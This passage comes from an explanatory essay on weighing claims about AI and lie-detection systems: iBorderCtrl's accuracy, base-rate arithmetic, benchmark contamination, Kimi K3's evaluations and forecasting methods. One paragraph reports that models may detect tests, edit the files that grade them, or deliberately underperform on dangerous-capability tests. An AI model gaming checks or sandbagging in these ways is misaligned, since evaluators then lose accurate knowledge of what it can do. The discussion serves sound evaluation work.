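The software was about 96 percent accurate when the training data included other moments from the same people's interviews. This resembles the error that made a watermelon seem emotional. When the people tested were not in the training data, accuracy fell to 76 percent for the truthful and 74 percent for the deceptive. O'Shea and colleagues published both results and explained the difference, but only the lower figures are relevant at a border, where the software would be used on new people.

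Even those figures are very uncertain, because they come from nine pairs of people. Scores for the nine deceptive participants ranged from 10 to 100 percent. If the nine are treated as a random sample, a standard calculation puts the true average between 47 and nearly 100 percent, so the software may have been no better at catching liars than guessing. The developers had also adjusted the cutoffs by hand using data from the same experiment, which may have inflated the results.

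In 2019 a reporter tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, and the software classed four of them as lies, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). One interview proves little, but four errors in 16 is about the error rate implied by the developers' own figures.

The project also ran pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The EU's official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, calls the results of some parts "very interesting and promising" but gives no accuracy figures. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. By his account, a 2021 ruling gave the public access to some general material but allowed the data on reliability and false positives to stay secret to protect commercial interests. Outsiders judging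 the system therefore have to rely mostly on the suitcase test with 32 people.

### What AI adds to lie detection

Better software has improved on unaided human judgment, but it is only slightly more accurate than careful manual methods. The largest review, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), covers programs that check written or transcribed statements for lies. It combines the results of 3,653 models from 289 reports spanning 25 years of research. Average accuracy was 74.4 percent on equal numbers of lies and truths, compared with about 70 percent for the manual methods.

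Many of the tests were weak. Only 12 percent of the reports used statements that someone could fully verify, and only 24 percent of the models were tested on data from a separate source. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on such data. In the most popular dataset, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well by learning how the two groups write rather than anything about lying.

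Large language models did slightly worse than much simpler programs. But the searches for this review ended in March 2025, only 12 of the reports in the main analysis used such models, and most researchers had just given them instructions without training them for the task. Today's models are far more capable and may do better, but they will still need reliable examples of lies to learn from and be tested on.

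Lies are no easier to detect on video. In *SVC 2026*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which 18 teams tried to build lie detectors that would work in unfamiliar settings. The training material came from courtrooms, laboratories and a television show. The winning program turned measurements of facial movement and emotion into written descriptions and had a language model analyse them. It was right 71 percent of the time. The next two teams' programs scored about 57 percent, and their results on a second measure suggest they gave nearly every clip the same answer.

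One of the training collections is unusually close to the loyalty problem. Eighty people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, first honestly and then pretending to feel the opposite. A person who praises someone they dislike is doing roughly what a disloyal party member does at a meeting. The researchers could label these videos only because the participants, unlike a party member, had no reason to hide whom they really disliked.

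### Screening 100,000 people

Accuracy in a balanced test says little about what happens when an organisation screens everyone. Take 100,000 people of whom 1 percent are disloyal, and a test that is right 80 percent of the time for both groups:

- of the 1,000 disloyal people, the test flags 800 and misses 200
- of the 99,000 loyal people, it flags 19,800 and clears 79,200

It flags 20,600 people in all, and 800 ÷ 20,600 is about 4 percent. This is the positive predictive value. The general formula is

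PPV = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate, s is the share of disloyal people whom the test flags, and f is the share of loyal people whom it flags.

The next table changes the accuracy of the test and the base rate.

| Accuracy in both groups | Base rate | Disloyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% |
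| 80% | 1% | 800 | 19,800 | 4% |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 8,000 | 18,000 | 31% |
| 80% | 20% | 16,000 | 16,000 | 50% |

For half of a test's flags to be correct, its error rate must be as low as the share of people who are disloyal, assuming it is equally accurate for loyal and disloyal people. If that share is 1 percent, the test can be wrong only 1 percent of the time. No lie detector described here is nearly that accurate. With the 74.4 percent average accuracy of AI programs that analyse text, and 1 percent of people disloyal, about 3 percent of flags would be correct. With iBorderCtrl's figures, and 5 percent of travellers lying, about 14 percent would be correct.

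The 80 percent test could still, in principle, help investigators decide where to start, because someone it flags is about four times as likely to be disloyal as the average person. But they would then have 20,600 people to investigate. At ten hours each, that is more than 100 years of work for one investigator, and the test would have missed 200 disloyal people.

A second test of the flagged people needs to use a different kind of evidence, such as financial records. A loyal woman whom the machine flags because her face is naturally blank will probably fail the same test again. If the errors on the two tests were unrelated, 640 disloyal and 3,960 loyal people would fail both, and the positive predictive value would rise to 14 percent. The National Research Council thought combining methods in this way was promising in theory but found no serious studies of it.

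### Performing the expected reaction

The arithmetic also assumes that people behave as they did when the developers measured the test's accuracy, but they probably won't once their careers depend on the result. The committee warned that people can deliberately alter everything a polygraph measures, and that serious spies have the strongest reasons and the most resources to learn how.

Suppose half of the 1,000 disloyal members learn to look moved at the right moments, so that the test flags them no more often than loyal members. It then catches 400 of the untrained half and 100 of the trained half. It still flags 19,800 loyal members, so the positive predictive value drops from 4 to 2.5 percent. The disloyal members it still catches would mostly be the less careful and probably less dangerous ones.

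Loyal members also have a reason to perform, since any of them might be among the 19,800. If everyone learns to nod and smile at the same lines, the scores will rise and the organisers may conclude that the lessons are working, even if the software measures smiles perfectly.

### Devices that work because people believe in them

A machine that can't detect lies may still get people to admit them. Psychologists have used this effect since 1971, when Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a procedure they called the bogus pipeline. Researchers connect people to an impressive machine and convince them that it can read their true attitudes, sometimes by having it "detect" answers the researchers had already secretly obtained. They then ask about something on which people tend to give flattering answers.

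In one early experiment, white American students described Black Americans less favourably when they believed the machine could detect their true attitudes than when they filled in ordinary ratings. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 studies in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (1993) and concluded that the procedure makes people less inclined to give socially acceptable answers. But participants in such experiments usually had little to lose. A party official who believes the machine works might confess his doubts, or he might try harder to suppress them.

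The National Research Council drew the same distinction for the polygraph. It thought screening might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, but that these effects would come from people's beliefs about the test, not from its accuracy.

American officials still use the polygraph against leaks. *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (Schneid, September 2026) described tests meant to find a leaker in the Defense Department. O'Neill (2026) drew on 27 years at the CIA to call such tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. By November the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with lie detector tests, according to *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026). Such a threat could frighten people into silence even if nobody took a test.

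Confessions can also make a useless device look accurate. If a machine flags 200 of 1,000 employees at random, and 50 of the 1,000 have leaked something, about 10 leakers will be flagged. If investigators question only the flagged employees and 5 confess, the agency can truthfully announce that everyone who confessed had failed the test. It would have got about as many confessions by choosing 200 employees at random without the machine, provided that the employees believed the selection method could detect leakers.

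A loyalty detector that does not work could therefore still do harm. It could end the careers of loyal people, lead to confessions (some of them perhaps false) and make a whole office afraid to speak. It could also give a manager an apparently scientific reason to dismiss someone he already disliked.

The device can also harm the people who run it. The National Research Council warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures and drive away skilled staff. A party that trusted an inaccurate loyalty detector might promote the members who are best at faking loyalty.

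### Measuring a group instead of a person

The best case for equipment like the Hefei centre's is that it could help improve the lessons, which is why the centre said it wanted the data. That modest use requires only an audience's average reaction. Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, as they did when researchers combined data from many viewers' faces. Nobody has to be labelled disloyal, so the base rate matters much less. The organisers can also check the readings with a quiz.

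Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect everyone. If a lecture takes place in a dim room and shadows look like drooping eyelids on camera, filming 500 people instead of 50 won't correct the mistake. An audience may also look attentive because people know they are being filmed.

A fair trial would use two versions of each of 20 lessons. The organisers would assign people to the versions at random, in several ordinary classrooms. Before giving everyone an anonymous quiz, they would record which version the equipment rated as holding more attention. If the equipment picked the version with the higher quiz marks in 16 of the 20 cases, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing does that well only about 6 times in 1,000. The equipment would also have to beat cheaper methods, such as asking people whether they were bored. If the organisers can tell from the quiz alone which version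 is better, they may not need the cameras.

A list experiment could provide ground truth even for how many people in a group accept the party's message. Researchers give half of a random sample four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four and a sensitive one, such as "The party's leaders deserve my trust." If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.8, about 70 percent of people presumably agree with the sensitive one. Respondents don't reveal their own view of it unless they agree with all of the statements or none.

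Researchers could compare such estimates with the machine's average scores across many audiences. They would need a lot of people, because even with 1,000 in each half, the 70 percent could easily be off by 9 points either way. A close match would be good evidence that the machine can measure how an audience feels about the party, but would not show that the machine can identify which members are loyal.

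## How to check an announcement and revise a forecast

Paired lessons and list experiments require access to the machine or its scores, which outsiders seldom have, so an analyst usually has to judge a claim by the checks it has already undergone. The most important property of a check is how often a false claim would pass it, because that rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The table ranks six common checks from easiest to hardest for a false claim to pass.

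| Check | What a pass establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | The system seemed to do the task at least once | The developer chose the task and can hide failures or human help |
| Self-reported benchmark | The developer reports a certain score on a fixed set of tasks | The model may have seen the answers, or the developer may have chosen flattering settings |
| Published method | Specialists can judge whether the approach makes sense | A sensible method may still give poor results |
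| Released weights | Outsiders can run the model on tasks of their own | Few people may have the hardware, or the interest |
| Independent evaluation on hidden tasks | The system did unfamiliar tasks under stated conditions | The tasks may not resemble real use, and the result goes out of date |
| Machine-checked proof | A precisely stated theorem is true | The theorem may be narrower than the headline |

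The order is only a rule of thumb, because a careless independent test can be weaker evidence than published weights that thousands of people have been using for a month.

### Demonstrations and self-reported scores

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a language model called Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes how the model designed a small computer chip in one 48-hour run and got it to work in simulation. That is impressive if it happens often, but one success doesn't show how often the model fails. If the model could finish such a job only one time in ten, a company that tried 20 jobs would still have an 88 percent chance of at least one success to announce.

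On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that viral demonstrations and early benchmarks might overstate how reliably Kimi would do real work. Enthusiastic user posts aren't always independent evidence. When Moonshot launched a later version in October, Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) noted allegations about paid influencers.

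A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It is harder to fake than a demonstration because the reported score includes the failures, at least as part of an average. Moonshot published 35 rows of scores for K3 and its rivals, with footnotes explaining how it got them. The methods described in the footnotes can affect how the models compare. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K3 scored 91.2 with a technique for condensing long sessions and 90.4 without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is listed at 90.4, so K3's lead depended on the technique. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own software around it and 67.3 with a different program, so the choice of software made little difference.

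Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about ability and not a direct measurement of it. The simplest theory of testing treats a score as true ability plus random error. For AI models, they add several terms:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Adding questions to a test reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of the developer's choice of prompt wording and settings. If a model's ability alone would earn 70 points, and the developer's chosen wording and settings add 4 and 3, the model will score about 77 however long the test is. A rival tested with someone else's wording might score 72 and still be the better model.

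Moonshot also reported scores on three benchmarks of its own, which nobody else could check at the time. K3 came first on none of them. On the launch page, Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". A company inflating all its results would be unlikely to volunteer this, though Moonshot also knew that anyone with a subscription to all three would soon notice the gap.

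### When a model has seen the test

Benchmark contamination is a form of data leakage in which a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of unfamiliar problems and has memorised the answers to 200 of the 1,000 problems in a benchmark. It will get those 200 right and about 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68 percent. An evaluator can look for memorisation by writing new problems after the model's training has ended. If the score drops to 60 percent, memorisation is a likely reason, but the new problems might just be harder. Giving both sets to several models helps to distinguish these explanations, because the evaluator can see whether one model's score drops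 much more than the rest.

Contamination normally raises a score, so it's a weak explanation for a low one. But both high and low scores can mislead for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in scoring. A programming model might inflate its score by editing the file that checks its answer. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might hold back, so evaluators would miss something it can do. Hidden questions protect against memorised answers but not against either of these behaviours, so evaluators also need to read records of what the model did during the test.

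### Published methods and released weights

A published method lets specialists look for mistakes like those that led to emotions being attributed to a watermelon. It is weaker evidence that the result is correct, because checking the result means repeating the work. Nobody is likely to train a second model of K3's size to check whether Moonshot's description is accurate.

Open weights are a model's parameters, published so that anyone can run and test the model. They make a false claim risky for the developer, because any competent outsider can expose it. Moonshot promised to release K3's weights by July 27, and TechInformed has since reported that the company released them along with a technical report. A dated promise like this is also a small test of the company's reliability, because anyone can check whether the weights were published on time.

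Few people can run K3 on their own hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more specialised processors. Most people will rent it from a hosting company instead, and the rented version may have different settings from the one Moonshot tested.

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claims before it publishes the model's weights. When Moonshot's October version came out, it was already available as a paid service and, according to Franzen, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had run its own benchmarks. Maier (2026) therefore slightly overstated the case in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* by writing that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until Moonshot published the weights. Evaluators still benefit from having a copy of the weights, because when they test a model through the developer's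 service, the developer can see their questions and can change the model without telling them.

### Independent tests

The strongest check most AI products will ever get is an independent evaluation, a test by a body that neither built the system nor gains from its score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security, instead of companies "checking their own homework". It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, roughly the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

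For now, a reader of an "independent" result should find out who chose the tasks, who paid and whether the company could have stopped publication. Brundage and colleagues note that developers often have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of tests that use confidential information. If a company can withhold bad results, the published results have partly been selected for being good.

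### A proof that a computer has checked

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

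A computer has checked the proof. This requires a person or program to write the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A fairly small program then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on the company's reputation or the confidence of its press release, so an analyst can completely ignore OpenAI's strong interest in the result being true.

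Suppose an analyst gave the claim a 1 percent chance before seeing the proof, and that a checked proof would accompany 90 percent of true claims but only one in 10,000 false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 9,000, which raises the probability to about 99 percent. No other check in the table could raise the probability this much in one step.

A person still has to check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. In this case, the detail to check is the outside force. The official prize problem allows one, so the result counts as a solution, but the theorem doesn't show that fluids blow up on their own. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that stronger result, with no outside force. Terence Tao described it that month in a post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

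Buckmaster also disputes the credit for the September proof, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The proof can't resolve this dispute, because it would be equally valid whoever had the idea, but dated drafts, messages and the model's training records might. The proof also can't confirm the 10,000 agents or the 88 hours, just as the Erdős proof couldn't show how many attempts OpenAI had made.

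Few capability claims can get a proof like this. There is no theorem that a camera can recognise gratitude.

### Clues about systems that nobody can test

Some systems, especially military and police ones, are never opened to outsiders. Analysts must then rely on the traces an institution leaves in its ordinary work. American analysts looking for Soviet missile sites did this when they estimated how many construction workers the missiles would need.

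Procurement records are often the most useful, because a buyer has to write down what it wants. A tender for emotion-reading cameras in 20 interview rooms shows that a police force intends to have them. The conditions for accepting delivery are more informative, because they show whether the system has to be accurate. If the contractor gets paid once the screen displays a score, nobody has to check that the score is right. Payment only after the system has been right about 200 unfamiliar people shows that somebody has at least thought about accuracy. A second order a year later suggests that the buyer was satisfied, though it may have valued the cameras for frightening suspects.

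Patents are weaker evidence. Examiners mainly check whether an invention is new and properly explained, and they rarely ask for a test of how well it works. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a sudden rise in published applications may reflect a decision the institution made two years earlier.

Staffing can show what an institution is not doing. John McCarthy learned a great deal about the Fifth Generation project by finding that nobody there was working on common sense. For a loyalty detector, a reader might check whether the team includes a psychologist who knows how to validate a test. A team with 30 camera engineers and no such psychologist has probably not measured the detector's accuracy properly.

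Computing capacity can rule some claims out. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six calculations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

At 400 trillion useful calculations per second for each chip, that training run would take about 100 days on 3,500 chips. An institute with 200 chips would need almost five years, so it can't have trained such a model last year unless it had more chips elsewhere, which is possible because chips can be rented or smuggled. O'Brien (2026) pointed out in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that Moonshot hasn't said what hardware it used for K3. The method doesn't help with the Hefei device, because a program that scores a few faces and brain waves could run on an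 ordinary computer.

A tender, six patents and a new team of engineers are good evidence of effort. Even together, they are little evidence of a working device, because one generous grant would produce all of them whether the device worked or not.

### Kimi K3's mixed results

The day after K3's release, the press claimed more for it than its developer, Moonshot, had. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), while Moonshot's page put K3 behind two American models. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its index of general ability, which fits Moonshot's claim better than Axios'.

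There was good evidence for the excitement, though. K3 had gone to the top of Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that visitors see. Arena's rankings come from people who compare the work of different models and vote. Moonshot did not write the tasks or cast the votes, so the ranking was much better evidence than a self-reported score.

A week after the launch, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a very different result from their tests of how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and must write code to exploit them. In "The Last Ones", it must break into a simulated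 company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", steps completed | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The decimal figures in the first row come from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Shen notes that the American models are unnamed.

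These results are consistent with the coding ranking, because Arena voters were judging web pages and ExploitBench tests hacking. Both tasks involve writing code, but a model can be excellent at one and poor at the other. The results don't refute Moonshot's launch table either, since it contained no hacking benchmark. They do show that K3's first place in web design didn't mean it had caught up in everything.

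The two agencies had good reasons to call their assessment preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench is public and uses known flaws, so some models may have been trained on descriptions of them. That might have inflated the American average, but it can't explain a score of zero. Even with that score, K3's true success rate could be as high as 7 percent if the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones.

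K3 also completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company would be harder to break into. The earlier open-weight leader, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged only 11 steps, so K3 was a clear advance on the models criminals could previously download.

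The comparison also doesn't account for safeguards, which matter to those criminals. The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do at their best, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so criminals may prefer it to a more capable model whose safeguards block them.

An American agency may not be a neutral judge of a Chinese product, since the US government has a stake in the score. It would have been better if a third body had repeated the tests. But the British also took part, and the assessment includes findings in K3's favour. AISI's later tests of Moonshot's models have been much more positive.

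### How soon a verdict expires

Also in July, before it had tested K3, AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. For each open model, the evaluators found the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on a set of 70 short tasks, and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It adds that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly.

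A model's measured lag in months depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on AISI's short tasks and more than seven on the main simulated network. CAISI found it about eight months behind on a broader measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The two agencies' findings on GLM-5.2 were closer. CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its developer had made much the same claim about coding, so a self-reported claim can turn out to be fair.

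Moonshot announced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 24. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The company also said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)).

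AISI tested that version too. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the ability available to everyone had risen.

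Moonshot's statement that it reduced the model's hacking ability could still be true. The model might have done even better without the cuts, and Maier describes them as aimed at writing working exploits, which is only part of attacking a network. Outsiders can't check the statement because they don't have the untrimmed model for comparison. Someone planning a company's defences can ignore the question, because they only need to know what the released model can do.

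An analyst who still relied on July's 32 percent in December would have badly underestimated Moonshot, even though the government test behind that figure was careful and sound. Brundage and colleagues think that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. A forecaster would get most of what they need from a note as short as "Kimi K3, July 2026, hacking only."

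AISI's July estimate that open models were 4 to 7 months behind held up better than the July score. Adding that gap to the release date of Mythos 5 gives October 2026 to January 2027 for an open model of the same strength. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. One success is limited evidence, and AISI had warned that its estimate might not predict how soon open models would match the biggest recent jumps. But it suggests that forecasters should track the rate of change as well as the latest result.

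High rankings also go out of date. On November 23, Arena (2026) listed no Kimi model in the top 15 of one of its front-end categories. Claude Opus 5.5 led that category by 16 points. On the scale such rankings normally use, that lead means voters would prefer its work to the second-place model's only about 52 percent of the time, so even a current first place can mean very little.

### The Hefei calculation, continued

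In the earlier calculation, the announcement raised the probability that the Hefei device can tell loyal party members from disloyal ones. The prior was 2 percent, and the result was 3 percent. We can apply the same formula to the later evidence, again with invented numbers.

More than four years have passed, and nobody seems to have published a test. The probability of such a long silence might be 0.3 if the device worked, since the centre could have wanted to keep the results secret, and 0.9 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, and the estimate falls to about 1 percent.

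Now suppose independent researchers had tested the device soon after the announcement, and it had passed. A working device might pass with probability 0.9 and a useless one with probability 0.05, which gives a ratio of 18.

| Evidence after the announcement | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.031 | 3% |
| No published test for years | 0.33 | 0.010 | 1% |
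| One independent pass instead | 18 | 0.55 | 36% |
| Two independent passes | 18 × 18 | 9.9 | 91% |

After passing one good test, the claim would still be more likely false than true, because it was so unlikely to begin with. In the earlier example, about 16 of the 18 institutes that announced a working device would pass the test, but so would about 29 of the 588 that announced a useless one.

The last row assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that a useless device that passed the first is no more likely than any other useless device to pass the second. This assumption fails if both teams use the same two films and the device passes by recognising which one is playing. A useless device that passed once would then probably pass again. If the chance of that is 0.6, the second ratio is only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and two passes bring the estimate to 45 percent instead of 91. A second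 test is most informative when it uses different people, different films and a different way of establishing who is loyal.

Four years without a test are also only one piece of evidence, so an analyst who multiplies the odds by a third every January will soon be far too certain. The absence of a test would be much weaker evidence if the centre preferred to keep a working device secret.

The 0.05 is the most generous assumption in the calculation, because it requires a test that nearly always catches a useless device, and nobody knows how to build such a test for loyalty. If the researchers had to use superiors' opinions as ground truth, a machine that only picked out confident, smiling people might pass half the time. The ratio would then be 1.8, and a pass would raise the estimate from 3 to about 5 percent.

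It's best to write these probabilities down before seeing the result. People who decide afterwards how surprising a result was tend to find that it supports what they already thought.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

Two analysts can argue for years about whether China "has loyalty-detecting AI", because they may not mean the same thing by it. A forecasting question avoids this by naming a task, a threshold, a date and a judge. The centre's most testable claim was about how well members master a lesson, and it could become a question like this:

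| Part | The boast | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Gauge how well members master political lessons | Predict each person's mark in a quiz after a lesson that is new to the device |
| Threshold | None | A correlation of at least 0.5 between prediction and mark, in at least 300 people whom the developers have never recorded |
| Date | None | Results published by December 31, 2028 |
| Judge | The centre | A university team with no funding from the centre or the party |

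The threshold should be high enough to matter and hard to reach by luck. Ten attempts are too few for most purposes. If the question is whether a model will succeed in at least 6 of 10 attempts, a model that succeeds half the time has a 38 percent chance of doing so.

The question also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test. If the answer is then "no", the forecast combines the chance of a proper test with the chance that the device would pass it. An analyst who puts the first at 10 percent by 2028 and the second at 40 percent would forecast 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent. A minister could easily read that as a low opinion of the device, when it mostly reflects the centre's secrecy. Asking the two questions separately avoids the confusion.

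Evaluators also change their methods, which can make a precise forecast question impossible to settle. In July 2026, a forecaster might have asked whether AISI would report an open-weight model completing "The Last Ones" in at least 6 of 10 attempts by the end of the year. AISI's main result in December came from new test networks, so a question tied to the old one could easily have gone unanswered. A looser question, whether AISI would find an open-weight model comparable at hacking to a leading closed model no more than six months older, would have survived the change and been answered yes.

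## What over-reaction and under-reaction cost

A minister who is told there is a 3 percent chance that the Hefei device can detect loyalty still has to decide how to respond. Acting on every frightening announcement would be ruinous, but some unlikely announcements describe capabilities that would do great damage if they were real, so ignoring them all would be a mistake.

### When a doubtful claim justifies action

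The usual rule is to act if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the claim is true, L is the loss that the response would avert if it is, and C is the cost of the response. Suppose a response costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20. It is worthwhile if p is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. At 3 percent the expected saving is only 0.6, so the minister should not pay for it.

The minister may be able to order an inquiry first. Suppose it costs 0.1 and establishes whether the claim is true while there is still time to respond. If the claim is false, the ministry loses 0.1. If it is true, the ministry spends another 1 and averts the loss of 20, a gain of 19 before the cost of the inquiry. The inquiry is therefore worthwhile if 19p is more than 0.1, so the probability that the claim is true must be above about 0.5 percent. The table shows the expected gain from each choice, compared with doing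 nothing.

| Probability that the claim is true | Respond at once (20p − 1) | Inquire first (19p − 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | −0.94 | −0.04 |
| 3% | −0.40 | +0.47 |
| 10% | +1.00 | +1.80 |
| 95% | +18.00 | +17.95 |

With these invented numbers, inquiring first is the best choice for any probability between about 0.5 and 90 percent. But that range depends heavily on the inquiry producing an answer in time. If the chance of that were only 50 percent, and the minister did nothing if no answer came, the lower limit would double to about 1 percent. An inquiry into whether a machine detects loyalty might never produce an answer, since nobody knows how to test for that, but it is much easier to find out whether anyone has bought the machine.

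Reversible steps suit doubtful claims for the same reason. If the response costs 0.1 a year for ten years and the ministry can cancel it after the first year, a false alarm costs 0.1 instead of 1. A six-month pause in buying a supplier's cameras is easy to end, but a new research institute is much harder to close because its staff will defend its budget even if the threat was not real.

The probability and the loss must also refer to the same claim. There is about a 95 percent chance that the Hefei centre had a prototype, but the chance that it had a working loyalty detector is lower. Multiplying 95 percent by the damage a working detector could do would overstate the expected loss enough to justify almost any response.

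### "Purported brain-control weaponry"

On December 17, 2021, the US Commerce Department added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), explains the decision in one sentence, saying that the institutes use biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry".

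The notice does not describe the weapon or give evidence that it works. The department did not elaborate, according to Janes' *US blacklists more Chinese entities*. Officials may have had secret evidence, or they may have relied on Chinese military writers who had discussed the idea, which would be evidence of interest in such weapons, not of success. The word "purported" suggests that the department was also unsure. Soon afterwards, Eisenman (2021) omitted that word, writing in *China Reform Monitor No. 1488* that the department had listed the institutes for helping the army develop "brain-control" weapons.

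The listing didn't depend on the weapon existing. The law requires reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation is acting, or might act, against American security or foreign policy interests. The academy is part of the Chinese army, so the chance that it supports the army is close to 100 percent. Brain control also wasn't the government's only worry. Eisenman mentions gene editing, and quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, accusing China of using such technologies to control its people and repress minorities. A minister applying the rule could have defended the listing on those grounds while putting the probability of brain control at 1 percent.

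Still, the measure was broader than it needed to be if brain control had been the only concern. It covers every product subject to American export rules, with a presumption that officials will refuse a licence. The 11 institutes include ones for blood transfusion, disease control and veterinary research, so a supplier needs permission to send them a centrifuge as well as a brain scanner.

Removing an organisation is also harder than adding one. According to the bureau's notice, a committee of four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Suppose each of five departments independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising a mistaken listing. A majority would recognise it 94 percent of the time, but all five would only 33 percent of the time. The committee can therefore list an organisation on fairly weak evidence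 and then find it very hard to reverse the decision.

### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

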